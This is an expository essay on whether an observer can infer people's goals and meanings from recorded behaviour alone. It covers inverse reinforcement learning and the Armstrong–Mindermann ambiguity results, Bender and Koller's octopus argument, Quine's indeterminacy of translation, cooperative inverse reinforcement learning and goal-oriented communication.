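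Economists usually deal with this problem by assuming that the reward for one action in each situation is known. In a well-known study of when a bus company replaces its engines, that action was replacing the engine, and its cost was part of the model. In a recent study of people reading serial fiction, it was giving up on the story, which the researchers valued at zero. Kang calls this assumption a normalization rather than a restriction, because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong value can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do in new circumstances. Both can be right because a wrong value can fit the data as well as the right one, so the data can neither contradict the assumption nor support it. Rawat and Rust also report that some predictions are the same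 for every reward function that fits the behaviour, so an observer does not always need to know which one is correct.

All these results assume that the agent is noisily rational, which has more than one interpretation. Economists suppose that people always choose what they like best, which depends partly on passing whims that nobody else can see. Machine learning researchers suppose that the agent likes to vary its behaviour for its own sake. Kang proves that the two models produce identical records of behaviour when their scales are matched, so no observer could tell from them which model was true.

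### False beliefs and odd desires

Behaviour depends on what people believe as well as on what they want. Suppose the woman turns left on a Monday, when the bakery is closed. She may want bread and have forgotten what day it is, or she may know it is Monday and like looking at the cakes in the window.

Economists have worked on a version of this problem since the middle of the last century. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives the example of a man paralysed by a neurological disease, who may or may not recover within a year. His wife can buy insurance that costs $10,000 and pays out $100,000 if he remains paralysed, and she is indifferent between buying it and not. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90 per cent chance of recovering, because a 0.9 chance of losing $10,000 then balances a 0.1 chance of gaining $90,000. But she may value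 money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If it is worth three times as much to her in that case, the same indifference implies that she thinks his chance of recovery is only 75 per cent.

An observer can always halve the probability that a person assigns to an outcome, double how much that person cares about what happens to them in that outcome, and predict exactly the same choices. Tsakas recalls that Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, admitted the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

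Tsakas's own solution adds a second uncertainty. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial, with an even chance of receiving the drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she presumably doesn't care which he took. Bets about the treatment, settled separately for the case where he recovers and the case where he doesn't, would therefore reveal her beliefs without interference from her feelings about money. An observer could then calculate from those beliefs how likely she thought he was to recover. The method replaces an implausible assumption with a much more plausible one, but someone still has to offer her the bets. A passive observer would have to find suitable ones already on record.

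Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which the two possible desires are opposites. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one unlikely hand could beat her, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls, meaning she stays in and they compare cards. She may want to win money and be going by the odds. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the better hand. Watching her on other occasions would help, especially if she once played against Bob knowing what he held. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that anyone who draws conclusions from such occasions is already assuming a great deal about how people work.

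If the observer knows either the beliefs or the desires, it can often recover the other. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players which assumes that a server wants only to win the game. Given that desire, one can infer from the direction of the serves how likely players think each kind of serve is to succeed. More often, economists fix the beliefs by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. That assumption would be risky for some people, such as the audience of a television astrologer.

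### Any goal fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption that people are noisily rational and ask what an observer could learn about goals without it. They assume the observer knows exactly how the environment works and knows the person's entire policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. No collection of broadcasts could supply this. For simplicity, they also assume that the person always does the same thing in the same situation and that rewards lie between −1 and 1.

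The observer has to split the policy π into a planner *p* and a reward function *R* such that p(R) = π. Their first theorem states that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Such a planner produces π whether the reward function favours eating bread or penalises it.

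This is a problem for an observer that wants to act on people's behalf. Its regret is the gap between how well it serves a person's goals and how well it could have served them. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the observer does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function. The observer can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function remains possible. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

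The planner in the proof is contrived. Computer scientists call results of this kind "no free lunch" theorems. They are common and usually cause few problems in practice, because although infinitely many explanations fit any set of observations, scientists can choose among them by preferring simple ones. The paper's surprising argument is that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem of inferring goals from behaviour.

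### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Three absurd explanations fit every policy. The first pairs the planner from the proof, which ignores rewards, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this explanation, the woman wants nothing and walks to the bakery automatically.

The second explanation uses a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Under this explanation, the woman wants to turn left at her front door, then to walk forty steps, then to push the bakery door, each for its own sake, and she gets everything she wants. The third explanation uses a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, so the woman always does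 what she least wants to do.

A simplicity prior doesn't rule out these absurd explanations, because they are nearly as short as the shortest one that fits. Suppose the shortest explanation of the policy is a million bits long. Running its planner on its reward function produces the policy, and the instruction to do so is short, so the policy itself can be described in little more than a million bits. Each absurd explanation adds only a short piece of code to that description, such as "ignore the reward and do this" or "give 1 for doing this", so it also takes little more than a million bits.

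A similar argument applies to the explanation a sensible person would give, which consists of a planner *p* and a reward function *R*. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of any reward function it receives and then does what *p* would do. Given −R, it turns the reward function back into *R*, so −p(−R) = p(R) and both pairs produce the same policy. If the sensible explanation is that the woman likes bread and is fairly good at getting it, the reversed explanation is that she hates bread and is so bad at avoiding it that she comes home with a loaf every morning. The reversed explanation takes only a few more bits to write down.

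Armstrong and Mindermann prove all of this, but their proofs don't yet show that a simplicity prior would choose the wrong explanation. They show only that the explanations' lengths differ by no more than a fixed number of bits. If the sensible explanation were 100 bits shorter than the absurd ones, the prior would favour it by 2^100 to 1. To complete the argument, Armstrong and Mindermann need the sensible explanation to be considerably longer than the absurd ones. They conjecture that it is and argue for this informally, because a proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and finding one would solve most of the problem.

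One of these arguments is that human irrationality is intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to state the size of every such effect. By itself this proves little, because the effects are already part of the policy, and the absurd explanations must reproduce them too. The relevant quantity is the *extra* information needed to divide the policy into wants and mistakes.

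Armstrong and Mindermann argue that separating people's wants from their mistakes takes a lot of information, because people draw the line in different places. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People given a famous puzzle about gambles disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions can alter what people say they value. A particular division into wants and mistakes would therefore contain information about who made it and when. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for making this division without finding one.

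This makes the conjecture plausible, but people could disagree even if a short rule existed. Human behaviour comes from brains, which may contain something like separate machinery for wanting and for planning. If so, the shortest program that reproduced the behaviour might be divided in the same way. The observer would still have to recognise which part of the program corresponded to wanting, and deal with the mirror image.

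The sensible explanation and its mirror image differ in length by only a few bits, and which one is shorter could also depend on the language in which the observer writes its descriptions. Engineers often describe a goal as a cost to minimise where others would describe it as a reward to maximise. In a language built around costs, a planner that minimises may well be shorter to write than one that maximises. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a more extreme case, in which someone designs a language where the sensible explanation is the single symbol 0 and every other explanation is enormously long. They exclude such languages by requiring that a "reasonable" language can briefly express a handful of basic operations, including applying a planner to a reward function and reversing the signs of both. What makes a language reasonable in general is an open question. Building the right explanation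 into the language would not help an observer that is trying to learn it, because the designer would have to know that explanation already.

Measuring simplicity differently does not help either. Counting running time as well as length does little to penalise the absurd explanations, because a planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would exclude all three, but an observer could then combine them and suppose that the woman acts mechanically in half of all situations and wants precisely what she does in the other half.

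### When the observer doubts that people are rational

The mirror image also causes trouble in the bakery calculation. The observer there knew that *b* was 1, meaning the woman tended to go where she wanted. Suppose it also considers *b* = −1, meaning she prefers worse options to better ones by the same margin. With *b* = −1, the probability that she turns left is exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(0)) = 0.12 if she wants the bakery and 0.88 if she wants the post office.

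There are now four hypotheses instead of two. A left turn has a probability of 0.88 if she sensibly wants the bakery or perversely wants the post office, and 0.12 if she sensibly wants the post office or perversely wants the bakery. If the observer starts with all four equally likely, a left turn makes the first two more likely and the other two less likely by the same amount. Each pair includes one hypothesis in which she wants the bakery, so the probability that she wants the bakery stays at 0.5. Further left turns don't change this, however many the observer sees, because the two hypotheses in each pair give the same probability to every turn she could make.

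Few people would think a person is as likely to act perversely as sensibly. Suppose the observer initially gives b = 1 a probability of 0.99. The table shows the probability that the woman wants the bakery if she turns left every time.

| Left turns | Observer certain that b = 1 | Observer 99% sure that b = 1 | b = 1 and b = −1 equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.873 | 0.500 |
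| 2 | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| 5 | above 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.500 |

The middle observer's confidence rises quickly at first, then levels off at 0.99, the probability it initially gave to her being rational. A few right turns would slow the rise but not change the limit. If the observer had also initially given the bakery a one-in-ten chance, the limit would be about 0.92.

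A confidence of 0.99 may be enough for practical purposes, and nobody seriously believes that people systematically seek out what they hate. Real cases are harder because the rival hypotheses are more believable. Smokers may smoke because they enjoy it or because they can't resist it, and both explanations are plausible. An observer that began with equal confidence in each would remain equally confident for as long as the two predicted the same behaviour. The objection that creatures that seek what they hate would have died out long ago works only if those creatures wanted to survive, and Armstrong and Mindermann reject the idea that human goals are the same as evolution's.

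The observer must get its confidence in human rationality from something other than the woman's turns. People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share normative assumptions about what counts as a goal or a mistake, and that they did not learn these assumptions by observation.

### Predicting everything people do

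An observer can still predict behaviour. In the last column of the table, the observer never learns where the woman wants to go, but it soon learns which way she is likely to turn. It gives a left turn a probability of 0.5 at the start, 0.79 after she has turned left once and 0.88 after she has done so three times. If she turns left with probability 0.88, no observer could predict her turns better.

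In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study agents whose reward functions are weighted sums of known features. They prove that the avoidable error in predicting an agent's behaviour shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, so ten times as many demonstrations leave roughly a tenth of the error. They prove the same rate for errors in the reward function itself, but their measure gives the most weight to errors that affect behaviour and none to those that leave it unchanged. More data therefore keeps improving the predictions but doesn't help distinguish reward functions that differ only by potential shaping, let alone mirror images.

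Armstrong and Mindermann consider the limiting case, in which the observer knows the policy from the start and can already predict every action perfectly. Speech is a kind of action, so the observer could also predict every word. It would know what a smoker would say if a doctor asked whether she wanted to quit, and what she would say to a friend an hour later. It would know that the man who read his wife's letters would apologise for three episodes if she caught him and never mention it if she didn't. It would also know what each of them would choose after a week of careful thought.

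The same reasoning applies to communicative intent. When a subway passenger says "You're standing on my foot", the observer could predict that the man she is addressing will move and that she will look relieved. It could still describe her as someone who wanted him to stay where he was and chose her words badly. No human listener would take this description seriously, but the recording alone does not rule it out.

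An observer could forecast cigarette sales without choosing between explanations of why people smoke, because every explanation that fits the smokers' policy gives the same forecast. But to give smokers what they want, it would have to decide whether to hand them a packet or hide it, and the explanations imply different choices.

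## The view that signals alone do not carry what speakers mean

An observer that could predict every word people say might still not know what any of the words meant. The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that any system that learned language from text alone would be in this position. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

### The octopus on the cable

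Bender and Koller call any observable piece of language a form, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of a speaker's mouth. They define meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language, written as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that people can use *e* to evoke. They use "communicative intent" more loosely than Grice, for more or less anything a speaker is trying to convey or get done. In their account, understanding an utterance means working back from *e* to *i*.

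A listener works out what a speaker means by combining the standing meaning of the words, which stays the same on every occasion, with knowledge of the situation and the speaker. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", for example, the sitter has to realise that this means putting a hand inside their coat. Bender and Koller claim that a learner given only linguistic forms could learn neither standing meanings nor intents, because both connect forms to things outside them.

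They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and begins answering A in B's place.

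Small talk goes well, because such messages are mainly social and only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. The octopus does not know what a coconut or a rope is, so it cannot try the design. But B often answered messages about ropes and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. The earlier messages never covered anything like this, and a useful answer has to work with real sticks against a real bear. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus would fail. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, generated "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it the same question.

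This argument has turned out to be a poor forecast about language models. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, report that current models can pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from a written conversation whether the other party is human. Those models have more to learn from than the octopus did, since developers also train them on people's ratings of their answers and often on pictures. Their training text also includes many descriptions of bears, while the octopus had only two people's messages. Bender and Koller deny that the amount of text matters, because people keep finding new things to say about new situations. Still, most of the models' information about bears comes from text, so a learner can evidently get a lot from forms. Bender and Koller's argument is stronger when the test is whether the octopus could pick out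 a coconut from a row of objects.

Bender and Koller make a similar argument about computer code. Suppose a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub without ever seeing a program run, and someone then asks it to work out what a new program will output. Critics pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Captions, dictionaries and recipes could help an observer of the human record in a similar way, but the observer would have to notice what they were for.

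### Seeing the rabbit

The octopus cannot see the islands, but the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that even someone who can see everything the speakers see could not settle what their words mean. Quine (1987) restates his thought experiment in *Indeterminacy of Translation Again*. A linguist has to translate an unknown language called Jungle into English, with no known language as a go-between.

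A linguist hears a speaker of an unfamiliar language say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and writes down "rabbit". But the word might apply to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to attached rabbit parts. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at one of its stages and some of its parts.

The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai. To ask that, she needs the Jungle expression for "is the same as". If the expression she has chosen really means "belongs with", a speaker who uses "gavagai" for rabbit parts will also say yes. She can get from whole sentences to single words only by guessing how to divide the sentences and which English words match the pieces. Quine argued that different sets of guesses could fit everything the speakers say, or would say if asked, and still produce incompatible translations.

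Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about goals is similar. A translator can offset a different translation of the noun with a different translation of "same", just as an observer can offset a different assumption about what the woman wants with a different assumption about how she plans. Quine thought it was a more serious problem that two translations could disagree about whole sentences and make up for it in their translations of other sentences.

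Quine's conclusion is also more radical than Bender and Koller's. They think the octopus misses something real, which is what A was trying to communicate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine held that nothing objective decides which translation is right, so there is no correct translation for the linguist to miss. If he was right, a superintelligence's inability to choose between two translations of English would not be due to a lack of intelligence or evidence.

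An observer that translated "rabbit" as "attached rabbit parts" might not be much worse off, either. It would expect to see the same animal in the same field and the same ingredients in the stew. Quine's argument is a much bigger problem for an observer that wants to know exactly what people are talking about than for one that wants to get by among them. The octopus, by contrast, has a practical problem, because it could not find the coconut.

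### A limit on reading without context

*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) expresses part of the octopus argument mathematically. In their model, a speaker in a context *C* intends a meaning *M* and chooses an utterance *U*. The context is everything apart from the utterance, including who is speaking, where they are and what they have already said. It affects what the speaker wants to convey and what they can leave out. The listener shares the context and uses *U* and *C* together to guess *M*, while a text-only reader has only *U*.

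They measure the reader's uncertainty by its entropy, written H(M | U). This is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions the reader would still need to ask to find out the meaning after seeing the utterance. It has two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the context, and the second is the uncertainty that only the context can remove. Cheng and Cotterell assume the first is small, because people usually understand each other. On that assumption, the reader's uncertainty comes mainly from missing context.

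Their theorem concerns a reader who has to choose among *n* possible meanings. The probability *p* that the reader chooses correctly satisfies

p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log(n − 1)

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the choice is correct, which is never more than one bit. The proof combines two facts. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how often anyone can guess correctly when a given amount of uncertainty remains. And no calculation performed on an utterance can add information about the meaning that the utterance lacked. The limit therefore applies to every possible reader, including one with unlimited text and computing power.

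One of their artificial languages has ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen words. Ten of the words always mean the same thing. The other five change with the context. For example, the eleventh word has meaning 3 in context 2 and meaning 4 in context 3. A listener who knows the context always understands correctly, but a reader who doesn't know it learns nothing from these five words. If speakers use them half of the time, the best possible reader will be right every time about the fixed words and one time in ten about the others, which is 55 per cent overall. The remaining uncertainty is 1.66 bits, for which the formula gives a valid but loose ceiling of about 74 per cent.

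Real languages also contain words whose meaning depends on context. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the context makes it clear. In Cheng and Cotterell's example, two people have just had dinner and one says, in effect, "have chewing gum?", meaning "do *you* have chewing gum?" If they had been talking about an absent friend, the same words could ask whether *she* had any. A reader cannot tell which meaning is intended from the sentence alone.

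Cheng and Cotterell tested this on Chinese television subtitles, without the pictures. They used 50,000 short lines drawn at random from a collection of 904,996, in which about a fifth of the lines left out the pronoun. Reading off the pronoun if there was one, and otherwise guessing "I", was right 85 per cent of the time. Six AI models, three of them trained on images as well as text, did little better, and none exceeded the calculated ceiling of about 93 per cent. The models were small, and Cheng and Cotterell expect larger ones to get closer to the ceiling. The calculation took into account only which pronoun a line contained, if any, so a reader who made good use of the other words might beat the ceiling.

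A second theorem extends the result to meanings that vary continuously, such as shades of colour. Its proof assumes that a guess close to the intended shade always falls in the same category as that shade. That assumption is false near the boundary between two categories, so the theorem about a fixed list of meanings is more reliable.

That theorem establishes less than the paper's title suggests. It limits what anyone can infer from an utterance without context, and a native speaker who found "have chewing gum?" on a slip of paper would face the same limit. It does not show that a reader could never learn Mandarin. Cheng and Cotterell also count earlier conversation as context, so a reader with the whole script has some of the context that the theorem assumes is missing. The previous line may well mention the friend. But a script usually omits who is in the room, whom the speaker is looking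 at, and the rest of the common ground.

The model also covers only a single turn, in which speaker and listener share the whole context. The inequality would hold without that assumption, but real conversations help an eavesdropper more than the model suggests. People who don't share a context misunderstand each other, and they often say so. If someone says "No, I meant you" to clear up a misunderstanding, the recording then includes the pronoun that was missing.

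### Meaningless speakers and capable listeners

The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that language models' sentences mean nothing, even when they look sensible. They reason that a sentence has a literal meaning only if the right kind of intention lies behind it, and that language models have no such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the first premise with an example. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is actually a piece of sports equipment. They expect most people to judge that she said something false, although there is a bat in the window, and they conclude that her intention helped to fix what "bat" meant. If an ant crawling through sand happened to trace the same sentence, nothing would settle which kind of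 bat it was about. A passer-by could read the trail only by pretending that someone had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think people do the same with chatbots.

Even if all of this is right, it concerns only whether a model's own sentences mean anything. A model could still find out what other speakers mean. The probe in orbit produces no sentences, but it could work out which kind of bat Sita had in mind, perhaps from the way she ducked.

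Hattiangadi and Schoubye add in passing that language models cannot interpret other people's intentions, because text contains no information about the things words refer to. They also object that a model represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whichever bat the writer meant, but this is true only when the word first enters the model. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, explains that the model then adjusts each word's representation to the words around it, so it represents "play" differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play".

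Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument for the claim about inference, although they use it for another purpose. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, which has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its members produced the same texts as English speakers, a model trained on those texts would be identical to one trained on English. Neither the model nor any other reader could tell the two communities apart.

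But it is hard to see how such a community could exist. If "hot" meant cold in English\*, its speakers would write "ice is hot", and their texts would differ from English ones. They could avoid this if "ice" meant fire, but then they would seem to be putting fire in their drinks unless "drinks" meant something else too. To leave every text unchanged, they would have to keep swapping meanings until the whole language fitted the world again. A few swaps might work, such as exchanging left and right in a world where nothing depended on the difference. The more people write about how things are related, the fewer such swaps are possible.

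### Meaning as a place among other words

This suggests replying to Bender and Koller that a word's meaning consists at least partly in its role among other words. Piantadosi and Hill defend a version of this view and apply it to words like "and". Someone willing to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of them from "A and B", arguably means *and* by the word. A learner could pick up that pattern from text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that an electrical switch that turns on only when both its inputs are on has the same pattern, yet nobody thinks the switch means anything. They have a point about "and", whose role is very simple. But the role of "ice" involves "cold", "water", "drinks", "skating" and thousands of other words, and it is much less clear what else could fill that role.

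Language models record these roles in embeddings, which are lists of numbers that act as coordinates. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar coordinates, so "cat" is near "kitten" and far from "truck". Van Duijn and colleagues cite studies that recovered arrangements of colours and directions from models trained on text. But such an arrangement is like a map without place names, and the observer still has to find out which part of the world each point stands for.

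Pictures might provide the names. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review evidence that models trained separately on text and on images arrive at similar arrangements. They quote the researcher Anders Søgaard, who explains that people describing a hike use words like "mountain", "trail" and "camping" together because they come across those things together. Photographs show them together for the same reason.

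To match words with pictures without any captions, a program tabulates how similar each word is to every other word, does the same for the pictures, and looks for the pairing that makes the two tables agree best. In one experiment that Ramidi and Scharp describe, a program used this method to assign photographs to ten categories and was right 51.1 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. Another experiment gave a program some known pairs of words and pictures, then asked it to match two new words to two new pictures. It was right about 80 per cent of the time with 21 known pairs and about 90 per cent with 83, where guessing would score 50. Matching also gets easier as the number of concepts grows, which should help an observer with a century of material. (The same approach can match the vocabularies of two languages.)

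These results count against one of Bender and Koller's thought experiments. They imagined a system trained on English text and, separately, on a large set of uncaptioned photographs. They thought it ridiculous to expect this system to say how many dogs in a picture were jumping, because nothing in its training connected the text to the photographs. The similar arrangements provide a rough connection. Sorting photographs into ten categories with 51 per cent accuracy is much easier than counting jumping dogs, but it should not be possible if text and unlabelled pictures had nothing in common.

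The octopus would still need some pictures, so Ramidi and Scharp suggest giving it a camera. It could then match its photographs to the islanders' words and use the words it had identified to work out what a coconut looks like. How well this worked would presumably depend on the photographs, since pictures of only the sea bed would give it little to compare with life on an island.

Ramidi and Scharp caution that some of the similarity may come from the models themselves, because developers train text and image models with similar mathematics, and that some common measures exaggerate how well two arrangements agree. People also produced all the data. Cameras record the light that humans can see, usually from the height of a human eye, and nobody knows whether an alien's concepts would line up with ours. This last problem is less serious for an observer of television, which can begin by matching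 our words to our pictures, since the same species made both. It would still have to connect them to its own concepts later, but by then it would have much more evidence.

At best, though, this method reveals what words refer to. Ramidi and Scharp cite sarcasm as a case where fitting text and video into a single arrangement can do harm, because tone of voice and facial expression carry information that the words don't. A speaker soaked by rain may say "Lovely weather" sarcastically, but the phrase has the same position among other words as when it is sincere.

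### Which broadcasts the argument covers

Bender and Koller accept that a learner who gets forms together with other data could learn meaning, to the extent that those data reflect what speakers intended. Television often supplies such data. Cheng and Cotterell borrow an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in which a builder shouts "Slab!" to his workmates. The word names a piece of stone, but the builder wants someone to bring him one. A film of the building site would show a man carrying a slab over, and if he brought the wrong one, it would probably show the builder's reaction too. Similarly, the pictures missing from the Chinese subtitles would often show whom a speaker was addressing.

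The octopus argument therefore applies most strongly to broadcasts that contain only words, such as telegraph traffic in Morse code or the text of news agency reports. It applies less to a radio play, which also has tones of voice and sounds such as slamming doors, than to a radio talk about interest rates, which has little besides words. A weather forecast is also mostly words, but a probe in orbit could check it against the actual weather.

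Television programmes vary just as much in how closely the pictures match the words. In a cookery programme, the presenter usually holds up the onion while talking about it. In a panel discussion about pensions, the picture shows the same four people at a desk whatever they say. To understand the panel, the observer would have to start with words it had learned from pictures, such as "onion", and work out words like "pension" from how words relate to each other, with fewer pictures to check its guesses against.

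Pictures are also of limited help when speakers rely on something nobody filmed. Bender and Koller quote the advice "Never ask two China trips to the same party", where a "China trip" is a person who has recently been to China. Footage of the party might make this clear, but if only the advice was filmed, viewers would just see a person talking.

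## The view that an observer must be able to take part

A guest who heard the advice about China trips could ask what a China trip was. If Banks, the linguist in Chiang's story, was right that such questions are necessary, a superintelligence that could only listen might fail, however clever it was, because it could not ask them.

### Watching and intervening

Suppose the probe films a farmer who often says "away" and his sheepdog, which often runs off around the sheep. To learn whether "away" is an order to the dog or a remark about what it is doing, the observer cuts the film into ten-second clips and counts how often the word and the running occur together. The farmer says the word and the dog runs in 40 per cent of the clips, and neither happens in another 40 per cent. The farmer speaks but the dog stays put in 10 per cent, and the dog runs while the farmer is silent in the remaining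 10 per cent.

If the word is an order, the farmer might say "away" in half of the clips, and the dog might run with probability 0.8 when he says it and 0.2 when he doesn't. The word and the run occur together in 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the clips, and the other three figures also match. If the word is a remark, the dog might run in half of the clips for reasons of its own, and the farmer might say "away" with probability 0.8 when it runs and 0.2 when it doesn't. This produces the same four figures, so counting more clips would not show whether the word is an order or a remark.

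An experimenter could play "away" to the dog through a loudspeaker at random moments. The dog would run 80 per cent of the time if the word is an order, but only 50 per cent of the time if it is a remark. Statisticians write the probability of running when the experimenter plays the word as P(run | do(word)), to distinguish it from P(run | word), which is 0.8 in both cases. The farmer and the dog might also both be reacting to straying sheep and ignoring each other. To distinguish this possibility from a remark, the experimenter would have to make the dog run and listen for whether the farmer says "away".

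| Explanation | Dog runs when the farmer happens to say "away" | Dog runs when a loudspeaker plays "away" | Farmer says "away" when someone makes the dog run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Remark | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Both react to the sheep | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Film contains some evidence that these counts leave out. If the word always comes a second before the run, the word probably isn't a remark about the run, although the timing would be the same if the farmer noticed straying sheep sooner than his dog did. An accident can also serve as an experiment. If the farmer lost his voice for a week and the dog stopped running, the observer would learn nearly as much as it would from using a loudspeaker. So a passive observer can sometimes work out what causes what, but it depends on such accidents happening.

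### Teaching on purpose

People also behave differently when they know somebody is trying to learn from them. Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats people as if they were unaware of being observed. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues instead describe a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the situation *s*, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and θ, a set of numbers describing what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, so the robot has a reason to find out what the human wants and the human has a reason to show it.

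Ordinary behaviour is not the best way to teach an observer what someone wants. Suppose a robot is about to take over a woman's errands and watches her go to the bakery. It doesn't know whether she would prefer the fishmonger or the butcher on the 100 days when the bakery will be closed. Each of those days is worth 1 to her if the robot picks the right shop and 0 if it doesn't. If she walks straight to the bakery, the robot will have to guess, and she can expect a total of 50. If she first makes a detour to the fishmonger, losing 2 in time and effort, the robot can learn her preference and she will end up with 98. Someone who was just buying bread would take the shortest route, so her behaviour would reveal little about which shop she prefers when the bakery is closed.

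The detour works only if the robot knows it is a lesson. A robot that took it for ordinary shopping might conclude that she wanted fish that morning, or that she had trouble finding the bakery. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to compute the best strategies for such games. In its solutions to larger games, the human teaches, the robot interprets the behaviour as teaching, and the human gets more of what she wants. Both players in these solutions understand the game perfectly, so the results show how much teaching can help but don't measure how well real people teach.

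People cannot teach the probe in this way, because they don't know it is there. They broadcast many lessons, but they choose what to explain with human pupils in mind. For example, a presenter showing viewers how to fillet a fish is unlikely to explain that people eat fish.

A willing teacher could not remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described, because their observer already knows every answer and lesson she would give. The cooperative game avoids this ambiguity by giving the robot a model of how the human's choices depend on what she wants. Taking part can reveal how people would behave in situations that no recording covers, but it does not establish which parts of their behaviour are mistakes.

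### Talking without a shared language

Taking part has a clearer advantage when the aim is to communicate. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) ask whether two intelligent beings could communicate meaningfully without any common language or background. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011) develop the idea into a general theory that treats communication as a means of achieving another goal. The theory relies on sensing, their term for the ability to check whether one is making progress towards a goal.

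A traveller who wants coffee in a country where she doesn't know a word of the language could try different phrases until a waiter brings her coffee, then keep using the phrase that worked. She never has to translate it, but she does have to recognise coffee when she sees it. The waiter also has to be willing to help and patient enough to let her keep trying after failed attempts.

In Juba and Sudan's original version, one party wants help with computation. It can try every possible way of talking to the other party, provided it can check the answers it receives, much as a person can check a completed sudoku without being able to solve one. But a blind search may take a very long time. A way of talking that takes 20 bits to describe is one of about a million, so at one attempt per second the search could last 12 days. With 40 bits it could last 35,000 years. A superintelligence would presumably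 make better guesses, but it would still need to find out which ones had worked. Juba argues in *Compatibility among Diversity* that sensing is necessary for a device that has to communicate with a diverse population of others.

This is a strong argument that a newcomer should be able to try things out if it wants to get something done, but a weaker one that it must do so to understand. The traveller could order coffee for a year without discovering whether her phrase meant "coffee, please" or "the usual", and Quine's translator would have the same problem. A passive observer can also check its interpretation of a language by using it to predict what speakers will do or say next, though unlike the traveller, it cannot choose which phrase to test.

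### What overhearers miss

In a 1989 experiment, the psychologists Michael Schober and Herbert Clark measured how much less people understand when they listen to a conversation without taking part. One person described a series of picture cards so that a partner could put a matching set in the same order. The partner could speak up at any time. Other people heard every word and tried the same task, but could not join in. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the partners were almost always right. The overhearers got about 80 per cent of the cards right in the first round and about 90 per cent by the fourth. Those who started listening in the third round got only 68 to 73 per cent right, even when they could stop and restart the recording.

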